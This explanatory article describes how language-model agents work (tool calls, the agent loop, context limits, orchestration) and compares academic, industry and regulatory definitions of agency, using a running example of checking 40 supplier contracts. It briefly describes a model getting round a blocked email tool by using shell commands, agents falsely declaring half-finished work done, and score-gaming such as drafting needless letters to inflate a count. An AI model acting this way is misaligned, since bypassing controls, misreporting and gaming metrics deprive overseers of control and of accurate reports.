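# AI agency: how it is defined, and how orchestration frameworks coordinate agents built on language models

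## How a language model becomes part of a system that acts

In the sense now common in software, an AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions, one after another, to pursue a goal someone has given it. Companies, regulators and researchers also use the term in wider and narrower senses. A language model is a trained network that takes text (and often images) as input and produces text. Other software carries out the actions, such as searching, editing a file or sending an email, and returns the results to the model. When several agents work on one task, an orchestration framework coordinates them by assigning work, passing information along and handling failures.

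In late 2026 people commonly use agents to write software, manage email, shop and handle finances, according to Darous's *Agentic AI* (2026), an overview from the French data protection authority. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues used OpenAI's own usage data to study Codex, the company's agent for coding and office work. They found that its active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, and that growth was fastest outside software development.

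### The model alone

A company with 40 supplier contracts might want to find the suppliers whose insurance has expired and draft a letter to each. An employee can paste one contract into a language model's input and ask when the insurance expires. Software converts the text into tokens, which *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes as integers that index into the model's vocabulary. The model produces new tokens one after another, and software converts them back into text, which may be a correct date or a good letter.

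On its own, the model cannot open the other 39 contracts, check whether the supplier has renewed since, or send the letter. It can write that the letter is on its way, but writing this does not send it. According to Darous, the first version of ChatGPT, in November 2022, was only a language model. It gained web browsing in March 2023, but did not get a general way to connect to outside applications until June 2025.

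### Tool calls

A developer enables a language model to act by giving it a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a specification of the inputs it needs. The model can then produce a tool call, which is a structured request to use one of the tools, instead of ordinary prose. *How tool use works*, a developer guide from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, says that the model "never runs anything on its own". The developer's software reads the request, performs the operation and sends back the result. For a few tools, including web search, Anthropic's servers perform the operation instead.

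Suppose the company keeps a register of insurance certificates. A call to it would contain the tool's name, a supplier number and an identifier for the call. The software extracts the name and number, looks up the certificate and returns the answer with the same identifier. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* describes this format in detail. Because one output can contain several calls, the identifier is needed to match each answer to its request.

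The model receives a tool's description and results but not its code, so a badly specified tool leads to bad calls. In *Building effective agents*, Anthropic's engineers report that the model in their coding agent made mistakes with relative file paths (addresses that depend on the current folder) after it had moved to a different folder. The mistakes stopped when they changed the tool to require full addresses. They spent more time on the tools than on the overall instructions.

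### The agent loop, step by step

One tool call gets one fact. An agent needs a cycle, in which the result of each call becomes part of the input from which the model produces its next output. This is the agent loop, and the software that runs it is the harness. In pseudocode:

```
context = instructions + tool definitions + task
repeat:
    output = model(context)
    append output to context
    if output contains no tool call:
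        return output
    for each tool call in output:
        if the harness permits it:
            result = run(tool call)    # may be an error message
        else:
            result = refusal message
        append result to context
    if turns or spending have reached the limit:
        stop
```

Only the third line involves the model. The harness does everything else, including the bookkeeping that lets the model's outputs build on each other.

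Here is how the loop might go for contract 17, with one tool that reads files and another that searches the certificate register.

| Turn | Model's output | What the harness adds to the context |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Call to read contract 17 | The contract's text: supplier number S-0417, liability insurance to 30 September 2026, renewals filed in the register |
| 2 | Call to search the register for "Northgate Packaging" | An error: the required supplier number is missing |
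| 3 | Call to search the register for S-0417 | One certificate, expired on 30 September 2026, and no renewal |
| 4 | No call; a statement that the insurance has expired, and a draft letter | Nothing: the loop ends |

When the second turn fails, the harness adds the error message to the context like any other result, flagged as an error, and leaves the correction to the model. The model can correct the call because the error message includes the name of the missing input, and the input itself is in the contract, which has been in the context since the first turn. According to Anthropic, Claude models will retry an invalid call two or three times with corrections before giving up. A conventional script would have halted at the same error unless a programmer had anticipated it. But if the register had returned only "request failed", the model would have had to guess what to change in the third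 call.

A developer can let some tools run freely, block others and require a person's approval for the rest. When the harness blocks a call, the model receives a rejection message as the result and typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed, according to Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*. Blocking a call therefore doesn't necessarily stop the model from pursuing its goal. For example, if a harness blocks the email tool but permits arbitrary operating system commands, the model may still be able to send the email with a command.

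The loop ends when an output contains no tool call, whether or not the task is finished. Nothing in the pseudocode checks that the model has read all 40 contracts. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, lists declaring a half-finished job done as a typical failure on long tasks, along with losing track of earlier decisions and drifting from the original goal.

Developers also need a limit for the opposite case, where the model keeps calling tools indefinitely. Anthropic's toolkit lets them cap turns and spending, but applies neither cap by default. These caps can stop an agent partway through a task. In the company's example, an agent repairs a program by running its tests, reading two files, editing one of them and running the tests again. A cap of two turns would have stopped it just before the edit, so the developer would have paid for the run without getting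 the repair.

### Context and its limit

A model's context is everything it can read when it produces its next output. In the loop above, the context only grows, but it can't exceed the context window, a maximum size that covers both the input and the new output. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a window of one million tokens for each of the company's latest models, with at most 128,000 tokens of output at a time.

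A million tokens is a lot of contract. If each of the 40 runs to 10,000 tokens, the whole set takes up 400,000, and an agent could read every one without reaching the limit. But a harness such as that of Codex sends the entire history again with every request. If the model reads one contract per turn, its successive inputs contain 10,000 tokens of contract, then 20,000, and so on up to 400,000. With *n* turns that add *k* tokens each, the total is

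*k* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2,

which comes to 8.2 million tokens here. At the listed price of Claude Fable 5.2, $8 per million input tokens, that would cost about $66, against $3.20 for reading each contract once.

In practice, running the model takes less computation than this, because providers can reuse the work done on any part of the input that has not changed since the previous request. Bolin explains that the computation then grows in proportion to the length of the conversation instead of its square. Reuse requires the old input to be an exact prefix of the new one, so when a user changes the permissions midway, Codex adds a new message to the end of the context and leaves the earlier one as it was. An early version of Codex listed some tools in an inconsistent order, which was enough to prevent reuse.

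A bigger problem than cost is that accuracy and recall decline as the number of tokens grows. Anthropic's *Context windows* calls this effect "context rot". An agent may therefore handle the thirty-fifth contract worse than the fifth, even with plenty of room left in the context. The usual remedy is compaction, in which the harness replaces the history with a shorter version once the context passes some threshold. Compaction can lose details that the agent needs later. If the summary keeps "contract 17: expired" but drops the supplier number, the next search of the register fails as the second turn did, but this time the missing number is no longer in the context.

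A large context window also doesn't guarantee memory. Chen and colleagues distinguish between how many tokens a model can attend to at once, how many steps a task requires, and whether information survives from one session to the next. An agent that reads all 40 contracts on Monday has no record of them in a new session on Tuesday unless the harness has stored its findings and puts them back into the context.

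### Where the pattern came from

The practice of interleaving reasoning with actions and their results goes back to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). The paper starts from a standard description of an agent, which at step *t* receives an observation *o*ₜ and takes an action *a*ₜ according to a policy π(*a*ₜ | *c*ₜ), a rule that gives the probability of each action in a given context. The context *c*ₜ is the whole history: (*o*₁, *a*₁, …, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ). *ReAct* changes only the set of actions, enlarging it from *A* to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is the space of language. An action from *L* is called a "thought". It doesn't affect the outside world or return an observation, but the system adds it to the context, where it can influence later actions. Between the second and third turns of the contract example, the model might produce the thought that the register needs a supplier number and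 that the contract contains one.

In the experiments, PaLM-540B, a Google model, received a few worked examples in its input and could take three actions: search Wikipedia, find the next sentence containing a given phrase, or finish with an answer. On Fever, a fact-checking test, ReAct scored 60.9%, compared with 58.9% for acting without thoughts and 56.3% for reasoning without actions. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several passages, ReAct scored 27.4%, slightly below the 29.4% for reasoning alone. The best results on both tests came from combining ReAct with repeated reasoning from the model's own knowledge.

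Yao and colleagues labelled a sample of HotpotQA failures by hand. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of failures when the model used reasoning alone, but none when it used ReAct. Of the ReAct failures, 47% were reasoning errors, including getting stuck repeating the same step, and another 23% followed a search that returned nothing useful.

Researchers dispute how much of this was due to the interleaving. ReAct had also beaten specially trained systems by 34 percentage points on ALFWorld, a text-based game of household tasks. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes its performance on such tasks to how closely the worked examples resemble the task at hand, and reports that changes as small as swapping in synonyms could disrupt it. This is a serious objection to ReAct as a theory of why prompting helps a model plan, but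 a much weaker objection to the loop. The loop's main benefit is that it puts fetched information, such as a date from a register, into the context, so the model need not supply it from its training. Agents today also rely less on worked examples. Anthropic, for example, trains Claude on thousands of successful runs with its standard tools for tasks such as editing files and running commands.

### Four ways to check 40 contracts

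The company can get its contracts checked without an agent. Anthropic advises developers to find the simplest solution and add complexity only when necessary, so it makes sense to start with a version that doesn't use a model.

Build A is a fixed script. It opens each contract, searches for a phrase such as "insured until" followed by a date, compares the date with today's and fills in a standard letter if the date has passed. The programmer has made every decision beforehand, and the script uses no model. It is cheap to run and gives the same answer every time, but it cannot handle a contract in which cover "ends twelve months after signature".

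In build B, a workflow, the developer's code still fixes the order of steps but calls a language model at set points. For each contract, the code calls the model to find the date the insurance ends, checks that the answer is a date, and compares it with today's date. If the date has passed, a second call produces the letter. With six expired policies, that makes 46 calls. The model can interpret clauses such as "twelve months after signature" and decide how to word the letters, but it doesn't determine the next step. If contract 17 mentions an amendment in a separate file, the model can include this in its answer, but the code has no step to fetch the file.

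Build C puts one model in an agent loop and gives it the whole task, with tools for listing and reading files, searching the register and saving drafts. The model chooses which contract to open first, whether to look for the amendment, what to do after an error and when to stop. The developer can no longer predict how many calls a run will take, and two runs may take different routes. Anthropic warns of higher costs and of errors that compound from step to step. The developer still makes some choices, including which tools the model has. If none of them can be used to send email, the letters remain drafts whatever the model produces.

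In build D, an orchestrator, here also a model, splits the task into subtasks, assigns each to a worker, and combines the results. Each worker is an agent with its own loop and its own context. The orchestrator might give ten contracts to each of four workers, or have one worker search the register while the others read. Orchestration can take many other forms, and the orchestrator can be ordinary code instead of a model. Within its subtask, each worker has the same kinds of choice as the model in build C. The orchestrating model chooses how to divide the work, what to tell each worker, and how to interpret the results.

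With ten contracts each, no worker needs to hold more than 100,000 tokens of contract in its context. By the formula above, the four workers together process 2.2 million tokens instead of 8.2 million, not counting the orchestrator's tokens. But each worker has access only to its own context. If two contracts with Northgate Packaging go to different workers, the company may end up with two letters to the same supplier unless the orchestrator detects the overlap.

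## What academic traditions mean by an agent

The working sense of "AI agent" puts the line between builds B and C, because a model chooses the next step in build C, while a programmer has already chosen it in build B. Philosophers, cognitive scientists and computer scientists had long before drawn their own lines for other purposes, mostly in other places. Two simpler devices, a thermostat and a chess program, help show where. The thermostat measures the temperature of a room and switches on the heating when it drops below a set value. The chess program takes in a position, searches through possible continuations and returns a move.

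### Acting for a reason

In the broadest sense, an agent is anything that produces an effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency* traces the English word to a 1471 treatise on alchemy, where it meant a force that can act on matter. Philosophers of action want a much narrower definition that separates what a person does from what merely happens to that person.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* traces the standard view to Elizabeth Anscombe (1957) and Donald Davidson (1963). On this view, intentional action is more basic than action in general, and acting intentionally is, at least typically, acting for a reason. Suppose someone intentionally turns on a light and unintentionally alerts a burglar. Alerting the burglar is still that person's action, because the same event was intentional under the description "turning on the light". If the person had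 instead tripped and fallen against the switch, neither turning on the light nor alerting the burglar would have been their action.

On this view, a reason combines a goal with an idea of how to reach it, like two premises of an argument. An employee wants to know whether Northgate Packaging is insured, and believes that the register lists certificates by supplier number, so she searches for S-0417. Davidson added a claim about causes, which became the standard theory. An action is intentional only if mental states such as desires, beliefs and intentions cause it, and cause it in the right way. His example of the wrong way is a climber who intends to rid himself of the weight of another man by loosening his grip on the rope. The intention unnerves him so much that his grip loosens by itself. The intention caused the very movement he had in mind, yet he did not drop the man intentionally.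 (Many later philosophers treat intentions as distinct from beliefs and desires, as do the belief-desire-intention models in computer science.)

This is a theory of human action, and it extends to a machine only if the machine has beliefs and desires. Most of its proponents are realists, who hold that having these requires internal states that represent the world in the right way. According to the encyclopedia, it is "far from obvious" whether artificial systems have such states. The rival instrumentalist view, which includes Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, holds that it is appropriate to ascribe beliefs whenever doing so helps to predict behaviour, which leaves little reason to deny them to artificial systems.

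Build C might well produce a line of text that states a goal and a means just before the matching tool call. A realist would still ask whether anything in the model amounts to believing what the text expresses. Davidson held in 1982 that only humans have the relevant attitudes, because having them requires linguistic competence. That requirement rules out dogs and thermostats more easily than it rules out a language model.

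### Agency without a mind

A bacterium that swims towards food seems to be doing something, though on most accounts it has no beliefs. Pacherie's *Agency* (2026) observes that philosophers who start from intentional action find it hard to give a positive account of such simple cases. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde wanted a definition that would let cognitive scientists start with the simplest agents and work up to more complex ones. In *Defining Agency* (2009), they propose three conditions for agency that are each necessary and together sufficient.

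The first is individuality, which means that the system must create the boundary between itself and its environment. A cell does this by producing and repairing its own membrane. A desk, a lamp and a computer do not, and they form a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them.

Next comes interactional asymmetry, the requirement that the system be the source of its activity. This is harder to define than it looks. Energy won't do as a criterion, since a gliding bird spends hardly any. Statistical influence won't do either, because someone diving off a cliff and someone falling off it move in much the same way for most of the descent. Barandiaran and colleagues settle on a weaker idea, modulation, which they write as

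d*S*/d*t* = *F*<sub>Q</sub>(*S*, *E*)

d*E*/d*t* = *G*<sub>Q</sub>(*S*, *E*)

Δ*p* = *H*<sub>T</sub>(*S*)

Here *S* is the state of the system, *E* the state of its environment, and *Q* the conditions that constrain how the two interact. The first two equations are symmetrical, since each side affects the other. The third is asymmetrical because, over some interval *T*, the system's own state changes *p*, which is a part of *Q*. For example, the diver's leg muscles change the conditions from standing on rock to free fall, after which gravity moves the diver.

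The last condition, normativity, is that the interaction can succeed or fail by a norm that the system itself generates. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease meet the other two conditions, since they come from a genuine individual's own body, but they are not actions because they cannot succeed or fail by such a norm. When a mother cat warms her kitten, the kitten has a norm, since it needs to stay within a certain temperature range, but the mother is the source of the activity. A bacterium whose metabolism steers it towards nutrients meets all three conditions.

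The paper builds its full definition from these and adds adaptive regulation. An agent is a self-sustaining network of processes that adjusts its interaction with its environment in ways that help keep those processes going. Its norms also come from this need to sustain itself. The bacterium ought to find food because otherwise it will stop existing.

A thermostat also regulates something and can fail, but a person chose the set temperature, and the thermostat is not harmed if the room freezes. Likewise, if build C skips half the contracts, the company bears the consequences. Barandiaran and colleagues explicitly exclude norms that an observer applies on the system's behalf. They do not require an agent to be alive, though, and suggest that networks of habits or of neural activity could qualify. So their definition excludes today's software, but not artificial agents in principle.

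The usual name for this, "minimal agency", is a little misleading for software. A bacterium can have it without having beliefs, but for a chess program it may be harder to achieve than agency based on beliefs and desires. An instrumentalist can say that the program wants to win a rook, but attributing beliefs and desires to the program does not give it a stake in its own survival.

### Definitions for people who build software

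Computer scientists needed a vocabulary for designing systems, and the most influential one is very permissive. Russell and Norvig, in the chapter *Intelligent Agents* of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, first published in 1995, define an agent as anything one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. What the agent does can depend on everything it has perceived so far, but on nothing else. Its behaviour is therefore a function

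*f* : *P*\* → *A*

from sequences of percepts to actions. This is close to the policy in *ReAct*, except that it returns a single action instead of a probability for each. Roli, in *Intelligent agents*, a set of lecture slides based on the book, lists thermostats as agents alongside humans and robots.

The chess program and all three builds qualify too. So does a language model with no tools, if the pasted contract counts as a percept and the answer as an action. This breadth fits Russell and Norvig's purpose, which is to help people analyse systems. They do not intend the definition to settle once and for all which things are agents. Even a pocket calculator could count as an agent that chooses to display 4 after perceiving "2 + 2 =", but treating it that way would not help anyone understand calculators.

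Most of the work in their framework falls to a second definition, that of the rational agent. For every sequence of percepts *p*₁, …, *p*ₜ, a rational agent selects an action that it can expect to maximise a performance measure *U*, given those percepts and its built-in knowledge *K*. In symbols, it selects

*a*\* = argmax<sub>*a* ∈ *A*</sub> E[*U* | *p*₁, …, *p*ₜ, *K*, *a*].

The expectation matters because a rational agent can still be unlucky. A pedestrian who crosses an empty street and is killed by a door falling from an airliner was not irrational to cross. The choice of *U* matters more, because an agent can score well by doing something useless. A robot vacuum cleaner scored on the dirt it collects can do best by emptying its bag on the floor and starting again. Similarly, if the company scored build C on the number of letters it drafts, the highest-scoring behaviour would include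 drafting letters to suppliers whose insurance is valid.

Russell and Norvig also give "autonomy" an unusual meaning. An agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge instead of its own percepts. Their example is the sphex wasp, which drags a caterpillar to its burrow and checks inside the burrow before pulling the caterpillar in. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches during the check, the wasp drags it back and checks again, and it will do this dozens of times. By this standard, build A has very little autonomy even if it runs every night without supervision.

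Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, a survey of the field, were more worried about the word itself. They feared that "agent" might become a "noise" term, and separated two notions. The weak one requires four properties:

- autonomy: the system operates without direct intervention by humans or others, and has some control over its actions and internal state
- social ability: it interacts with other agents, and possibly with humans, through some kind of communication language
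- reactivity: it perceives its environment and responds in good time to changes
- pro-activeness: it takes the initiative in pursuit of goals, instead of only responding.

A thermostat reacts but never takes the initiative, and it doesn't communicate with anyone. Build C does much better because it can report to an employee in ordinary language and look for an amendment that the task never mentioned. The chess program falls short mainly on social ability. That seems a strange reason to deny that something is an agent, though the requirement makes more sense given that researchers hoped to build systems such as air-traffic control systems that negotiate with one another. Wooldridge later stopped insisting on social ability. Lecture slides by Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013) present the thermostat as a "simple (uninteresting)" agent with the delegated goal of maintaining room temperature.

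The strong notion adds that people either conceive of the system or implement it in terms more usual for humans, such as knowledge, belief, intention and obligation. This is weaker than it sounds, because it is enough that describing the system in these terms is useful. Wooldridge and Jennings, following Yoav Shoham, limit this by noting that one could coherently describe a light switch as an agent that transmits current when it believes we want it to, but that this is pointless when a simpler mechanical explanation is available. Even so, a software engineer can accept the strong notion without taking a position on whether programs have minds, while a realist about Davidson's theory cannot avoid taking one.

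Franklin and Graesser (1996) define an autonomous agent in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* as a system that is part of an environment, senses it, and acts on it over time "in pursuit of its own agenda", so as to affect what it senses in the future. An agenda can be the agent's own even if someone else built it in, so this condition is much easier to meet than Barandiaran and colleagues' normativity condition.

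Feedback separates agents from other programs. A payroll program takes input and produces output, but its output does not normally affect what it senses later, and it runs once and then waits for someone to call it again. An ordinary spell checker fails for the same reasons, while one that corrects errors as a person types might pass. Build A is like the payroll program in all relevant respects. It saves letters, but they do not affect which contract it opens next. Build B's output does not change what it reads either, since the code works through the same contracts in the same order regardless. In build C, each call determines what the model reads next. Franklin and Graesser, writing long before language models could use tools, therefore put the line between builds B and C, as the working sense does. They also accept that a thermostat is an agent.

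### Degrees instead of a boundary

More recent accounts give up the search for a boundary. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, wanted to help researchers anticipate harms, and to counter the view that developers fully control what their systems do. They name four characteristics that tend to increase a system's agency, particularly in combination:

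- underspecification: how far the system can accomplish a goal without concrete instructions on how to do it
- directness of impact: how far its actions affect the world without a human in between
- goal-directedness: how far it acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective
- long-term planning: how far it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predicts over a long horizon.

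Their example is a literature review. With a search engine, a person types the queries, picks the papers and writes the notes. A more agentic system needs only the topic. Build C is more agentic than build B in the same way, because the company no longer specifies the route. Giving build C a tool that sends email would also increase its agency, through directness of impact, without changing the model.

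Chan and colleagues distinguish agency from autonomy. Many factory robots run for long periods without an operator, but they affect only the product in front of them, so, according to the paper, they "do not have agency". Chan and colleagues do not treat agency as all-or-nothing, so this claim makes more sense if it means that the robots have very little agency.

They also respond to critics who call AI agency a myth that hides the people who build and profit from these systems. They agree that responsibility stays with people, and point out that an employer can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee does harm. But they defend using the word "agency" for AI, arguing that people who assume software cannot have agency will not notice when they are handing over their own.

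Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) wrote *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* for people who have to decide how much oversight a system needs. They give each system an "agentic profile" instead of ruling on whether it is an agent. The profile has four dimensions: autonomy (acting without external direction or control), efficacy (causal influence on the world), goal complexity, and generality across domains. It does not require human-like mental states. A robot, for example, can cross a room and carry out complex tasks there without having human-like beliefs about the room.

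The dimensions come from a comparison of seven definitions in computer science, including those of Russell and Norvig and of Franklin and Graesser. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel find autonomy in all seven, but Russell and Norvig's definition mentions only perceiving and acting. When Russell and Norvig discuss autonomy later, they mean something different by it than Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do.

### Thermostats in, software out

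The table applies each account to the five cases. Franklin and Graesser classify the thermostat themselves, but most of the other entries are inferences from the wording of the definitions.

| Account | Thermostat | Chess program | A: script | B: workflow | C: agent loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard theory of action, realist reading | No | Disputed | No | Disputed | Disputed |
| Barandiaran and colleagues | No | No | No | No | No |
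| Russell and Norvig | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wooldridge and Jennings, weak | No | Nearly | No | No | Yes |
| Wooldridge and Jennings, strong | No | Nearly | No | No | Yes, if mental terms help explain it |
| Franklin and Graesser | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Chan and colleagues | Direct impact, no planning | Plans, little impact | Fully specified | Mostly specified | Underspecified, plans |
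| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Simple goal, one domain | Harder goal, one domain | Simple goal, one domain | Little autonomy | More autonomy, harder goal |

One objection to the yes-or-no definitions is that they are useless for the systems people now argue about. The broad ones put build C in the same class as a thermostat. The demanding ones exclude all current software or make its status depend on an unsolved problem in the philosophy of mind. Only the weak and strong notions of 1995 include build C and exclude the thermostat, partly because they require social ability.

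Franklin and Graesser anticipated half of this objection. They concede that their class of agents is too large to be useful as it stands, and propose narrowing it by adding properties such as learning, planning or mobility. Graded accounts provide a more general reply, that agency comes in degrees and a thermostat has very little of it. This works well for the broad definitions, because placing a thermostat near the bottom of a scale is much less awkward than simply calling it an agent.

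The reply works less well against the demanding definitions. Barandiaran and colleagues allow norms to be stronger or weaker, but they still require the norms to come from the system. More autonomy and longer plans would not turn the company's goal into build C's own. Wissuchek and Zschech (2025) drop this requirement in *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems*. They set aside mental states and combine minimal agency with an older account of artificial agents to produce a spectrum based on interactivity, autonomy, adaptability and normativity. They conclude that systems built on large models meet all four conditions more fully than other kinds of AI. But by normativity they mean only that specific goals guide the behaviour, and they accept goals that users supply. Their spectrum therefore doesn't measure minimal agency, though it may be useful to a company choosing software.

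A better answer to the demanding definitions is that they describe different kinds of agency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the standard theory can be right about intentional agency even if bacteria may have a more basic kind. It is then consistent to say that Build C lacks minimal agency, that its intentional agency is disputed, and that it scores high on the characteristics that matter for anticipating harm.

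Scoring agency by degree on several dimensions does not produce a single ranking. If *x*ᵢ and *y*ᵢ are the scores of two systems on dimension *i*, the first is clearly more agentic only if *x*ᵢ ≥ *y*ᵢ on every dimension and *x*ᵢ > *y*ᵢ on at least one. On the four characteristics of Chan and colleagues, build C is clearly more agentic than build B, but not than the thermostat. The thermostat scores higher on directness because it heats the room with no human in between, whereas build C's letters wait as drafts until an employee sends them. Ranking build C above the thermostat overall means giving planning and underspecification more weight than directness. That is a sensible choice, but someone worried about immediate physical harm might choose differently.

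Researchers do not agree on the dimensions of agency either. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, report that the term still lacks a standard definition, and organise their survey around environmental interaction, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour and temporal coherence. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, want regulators to be able to limit a system's agency without limiting its intelligence, and choose preference rigidity, independent operation and goal persistence. Both lists include independence and the pursuit of goals, but adaptation, on the first, can conflict with rigidity, on the second. If build C has settled on a formal style for its letters but readily drops it when an employee objects, this would count towards its agency on the first list and against it on the second.

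## How companies and public bodies define AI agents and agentic AI

Companies define agents to tell customers what they sell and developers what to build, while regulators define them to establish which systems a rule covers. According to Darous, searches for "AI agent" and "agentic AI" rose sharply from November 2024, and by then people were using the terms in many ways. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, Willison (2025) reports collecting 211 definitions on Twitter, which Google's Gemini model sorted into 13 groups.

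### Who controls the steps

Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, defines an agent based on a language model as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". This is the loop in build C, and having a goal implies that it eventually stops. Willison considered requiring that a user set the goal, but decided against it because one model can set a goal for another, as the orchestrator does for the workers in build D. The definition also leaves out memory. The earlier steps in the context already serve as short-term memory, and a developer can add long-term memory through extra tools.

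Willison (2025) had heard a shorter version that May from Hannah Moran of Anthropic, who told a workshop that agents are "models using tools in a loop". He claims agreement only among people who build with language models. Business customers often use "agent" to mean a replacement for an employee, a usage Willison rejects because software cannot take responsibility for its actions.

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". OpenAI then narrows this definition to systems in which a language model controls the steps, selects the tools and determines when the task is complete. It excludes applications that contain a model but don't let it control the steps, such as simple chatbots and programs that classify the sentiment of a text. The narrower definition excludes both build A and build B, although build A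 would fit the quoted wording because it can do its job every night without anyone's help.

OpenAI has defined agents in different ways. Its *A business leader's guide to working with agents* describes a system that can "plan, decide, and act independently to achieve a goal" within limits that humans set. The press pack for its October 2025 developer event described agents only as doing work independently for the user, which Willison (2025) criticised as much too vague. OpenAI's product names have added to the confusion, because "ChatGPT agent" operated a web browser, while the "Agents SDK" is a toolkit for building systems much closer to Willison's own definition.

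In *Building effective agents*, Anthropic divides "agentic systems" into workflows and agents. In a workflow, models and tools follow paths that a developer has written in code. In an agent, the model directs its own process and use of tools. By these definitions, build B is a workflow and build C is an agent, and both are agentic systems.

The distinction between workflows and agents is not sharp, because a model can make choices within a workflow. In routing, one of Anthropic's workflow patterns, a model classifies an input and the code sends it down the matching branch. If build B used a model to sort expired policies into urgent and ordinary cases, with a different letter for each, the model would choose the next step, but only from two that a developer had written. Anthropic also lists "orchestrator-workers" as a workflow, although a central model works out the subtasks, delegates them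 and combines the results. This may be because the developer still fixes the outline of splitting, delegating and combining. Build D follows that outline, but each of its workers has its own agent loop, so it contains agents even if the whole counts as a workflow.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent more broadly, as an AI system with tools that let it take actions. The study analysed nearly a million tool calls by customers' systems. Anthropic could not reliably link separate requests into sessions, so it needed a definition it could apply to single calls. The two definitions can conflict. If a developer let the model in build B search the certificate register once while it looks for a date, build B would still be a workflow under the older definition but would become an agent under the newer one.

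Other companies use "workflow" differently from Anthropic. In Google Cloud's *What are agentic workflows?*, the language model decides what the agent does next, so Google's "agentic workflow" is closer to what Anthropic calls an agent than to what it calls a workflow. OpenAI uses "workflow" for any sequence of steps that meets a user's goal, whether code or a model controls it. A customer who asks several vendors for a workflow could receive build B from one and build C from another.

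### The one feature every company requires

*Lost in Definition* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, compares leading companies' definitions on seven features: autonomy, reliance on a language model, learning from feedback, memory, planning, collaboration and perception. It reports that autonomy was the only feature every company required. On the other six, companies differed in emphasis or did not mention the feature.

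Companies broadly agree that agents are autonomous, but they disagree about which systems qualify. IBM and Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describe a range of agents, from simple reactive ones that follow strict rules to ones that update their behaviour from past actions. IBM, like OpenAI, excludes chatbots, but the consultancy McKinsey suggests that anyone who has asked a model for a sonnet has already encountered a rudimentary agent. A script such as build A might therefore count as a very simple agent for IBM, while a fluent chatbot would not. A reader of McKinsey would probably expect the chatbot to count rather than the script.

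*Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) combines documentation from six developers to find common ground: Anthropic, Google Cloud, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and C3.ai. Its composite definition describes a system that pursues defined goals, perceives its context, plans, and takes several steps using tools, other systems and other agents. Once someone has set the objectives, the system needs little human intervention, though it adapts to human feedback and stays within its instructions. This definition describes a typical agent in 2026 well, but it is less useful as a test of whether a system is an agent. Willison's formula doesn't require planning, and Anthropic's 2026 definition doesn't require several steps. A system that lacks one of the listed features could still be an agent for most of the six companies.

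### What public bodies mean

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, has made the most detailed official attempt to define AI agents and agentic AI. Its February 2026 report, *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, maps existing definitions of agents to the elements of its earlier definition of an AI system, which has influenced legislation. According to *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*, a marketing trade article from PPC Land, all 18 sources in the review mentioned objectives and outputs, but only four mentioned data. Autonomy was also prevalent, while influence on the environment and adaptiveness appeared often but not in every source.

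The OECD concludes in *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* that an AI agent perceives its environment and acts on it with some autonomy, uses tools when needed to reach specific goals, and adapts to changing inputs. It says "agentic AI" generally means several coordinated agents that divide up tasks, collaborate, and pursue complex objectives over long periods with little supervision.

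According to PPC Land, the OECD paper also distinguishes autonomy from agency. Autonomy is the capacity to act without direct human involvement, while agency involves formulating goals independently, reasoning over the long term and adapting strategy. A thermostat has autonomy in this sense, but not agency. The OECD's "AI agent" may therefore have no agency, because the definition requires it to pursue goals but not to formulate them. Build C is an example, since the company gives it the goal.

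The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* reports broad agreement that an agent must be able to process input from its environment and act on it, for example by calling functions. It adds that people sometimes use "agentic AI" for more sophisticated systems of several agents, but that the relation between the terms is still evolving. An earlier Commission report on the European market, which Osmond and Jego quote, calls agentic AI "a multi-agent system" without this caveat.

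That report also characterises agentic AI by "autonomous decision-making and action" and by an ability to set its own goals, then plan and carry out the work. Osmond and Jego quote nearly the same words from Google Cloud's definition. The overlap is consistent with CSIS's complaint that industry is largely setting the initial definition of an agent, though it does not show who borrowed from whom.

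Data protection authorities each define these terms in their own way, and Darous compares several of the definitions. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, says that AI agents are single systems and that agentic AI "goes further by coordinating multiple agents". The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) defines an agent as any software or system that performs tasks or processes, with "varying levels of sophistication and autonomy", which is broad enough to include build A. The ICO reserves "agentic AI" for systems that combine language models or similar models with other tools, so it distinguishes the two terms by technology rather than by the number of agents.

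Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, defines an AI agent as an AI system that uses language models to achieve objectives. Read literally, this includes build B, even though its model chooses none of the steps. The AEPD defines an agentic AI system as consisting of "one or more agents", so a single agent is enough, although Darous groups this definition with those that require several. CIANum, a French advisory council on AI and digital technology, uses a single definition for both terms and recommends the term "agentic AI".

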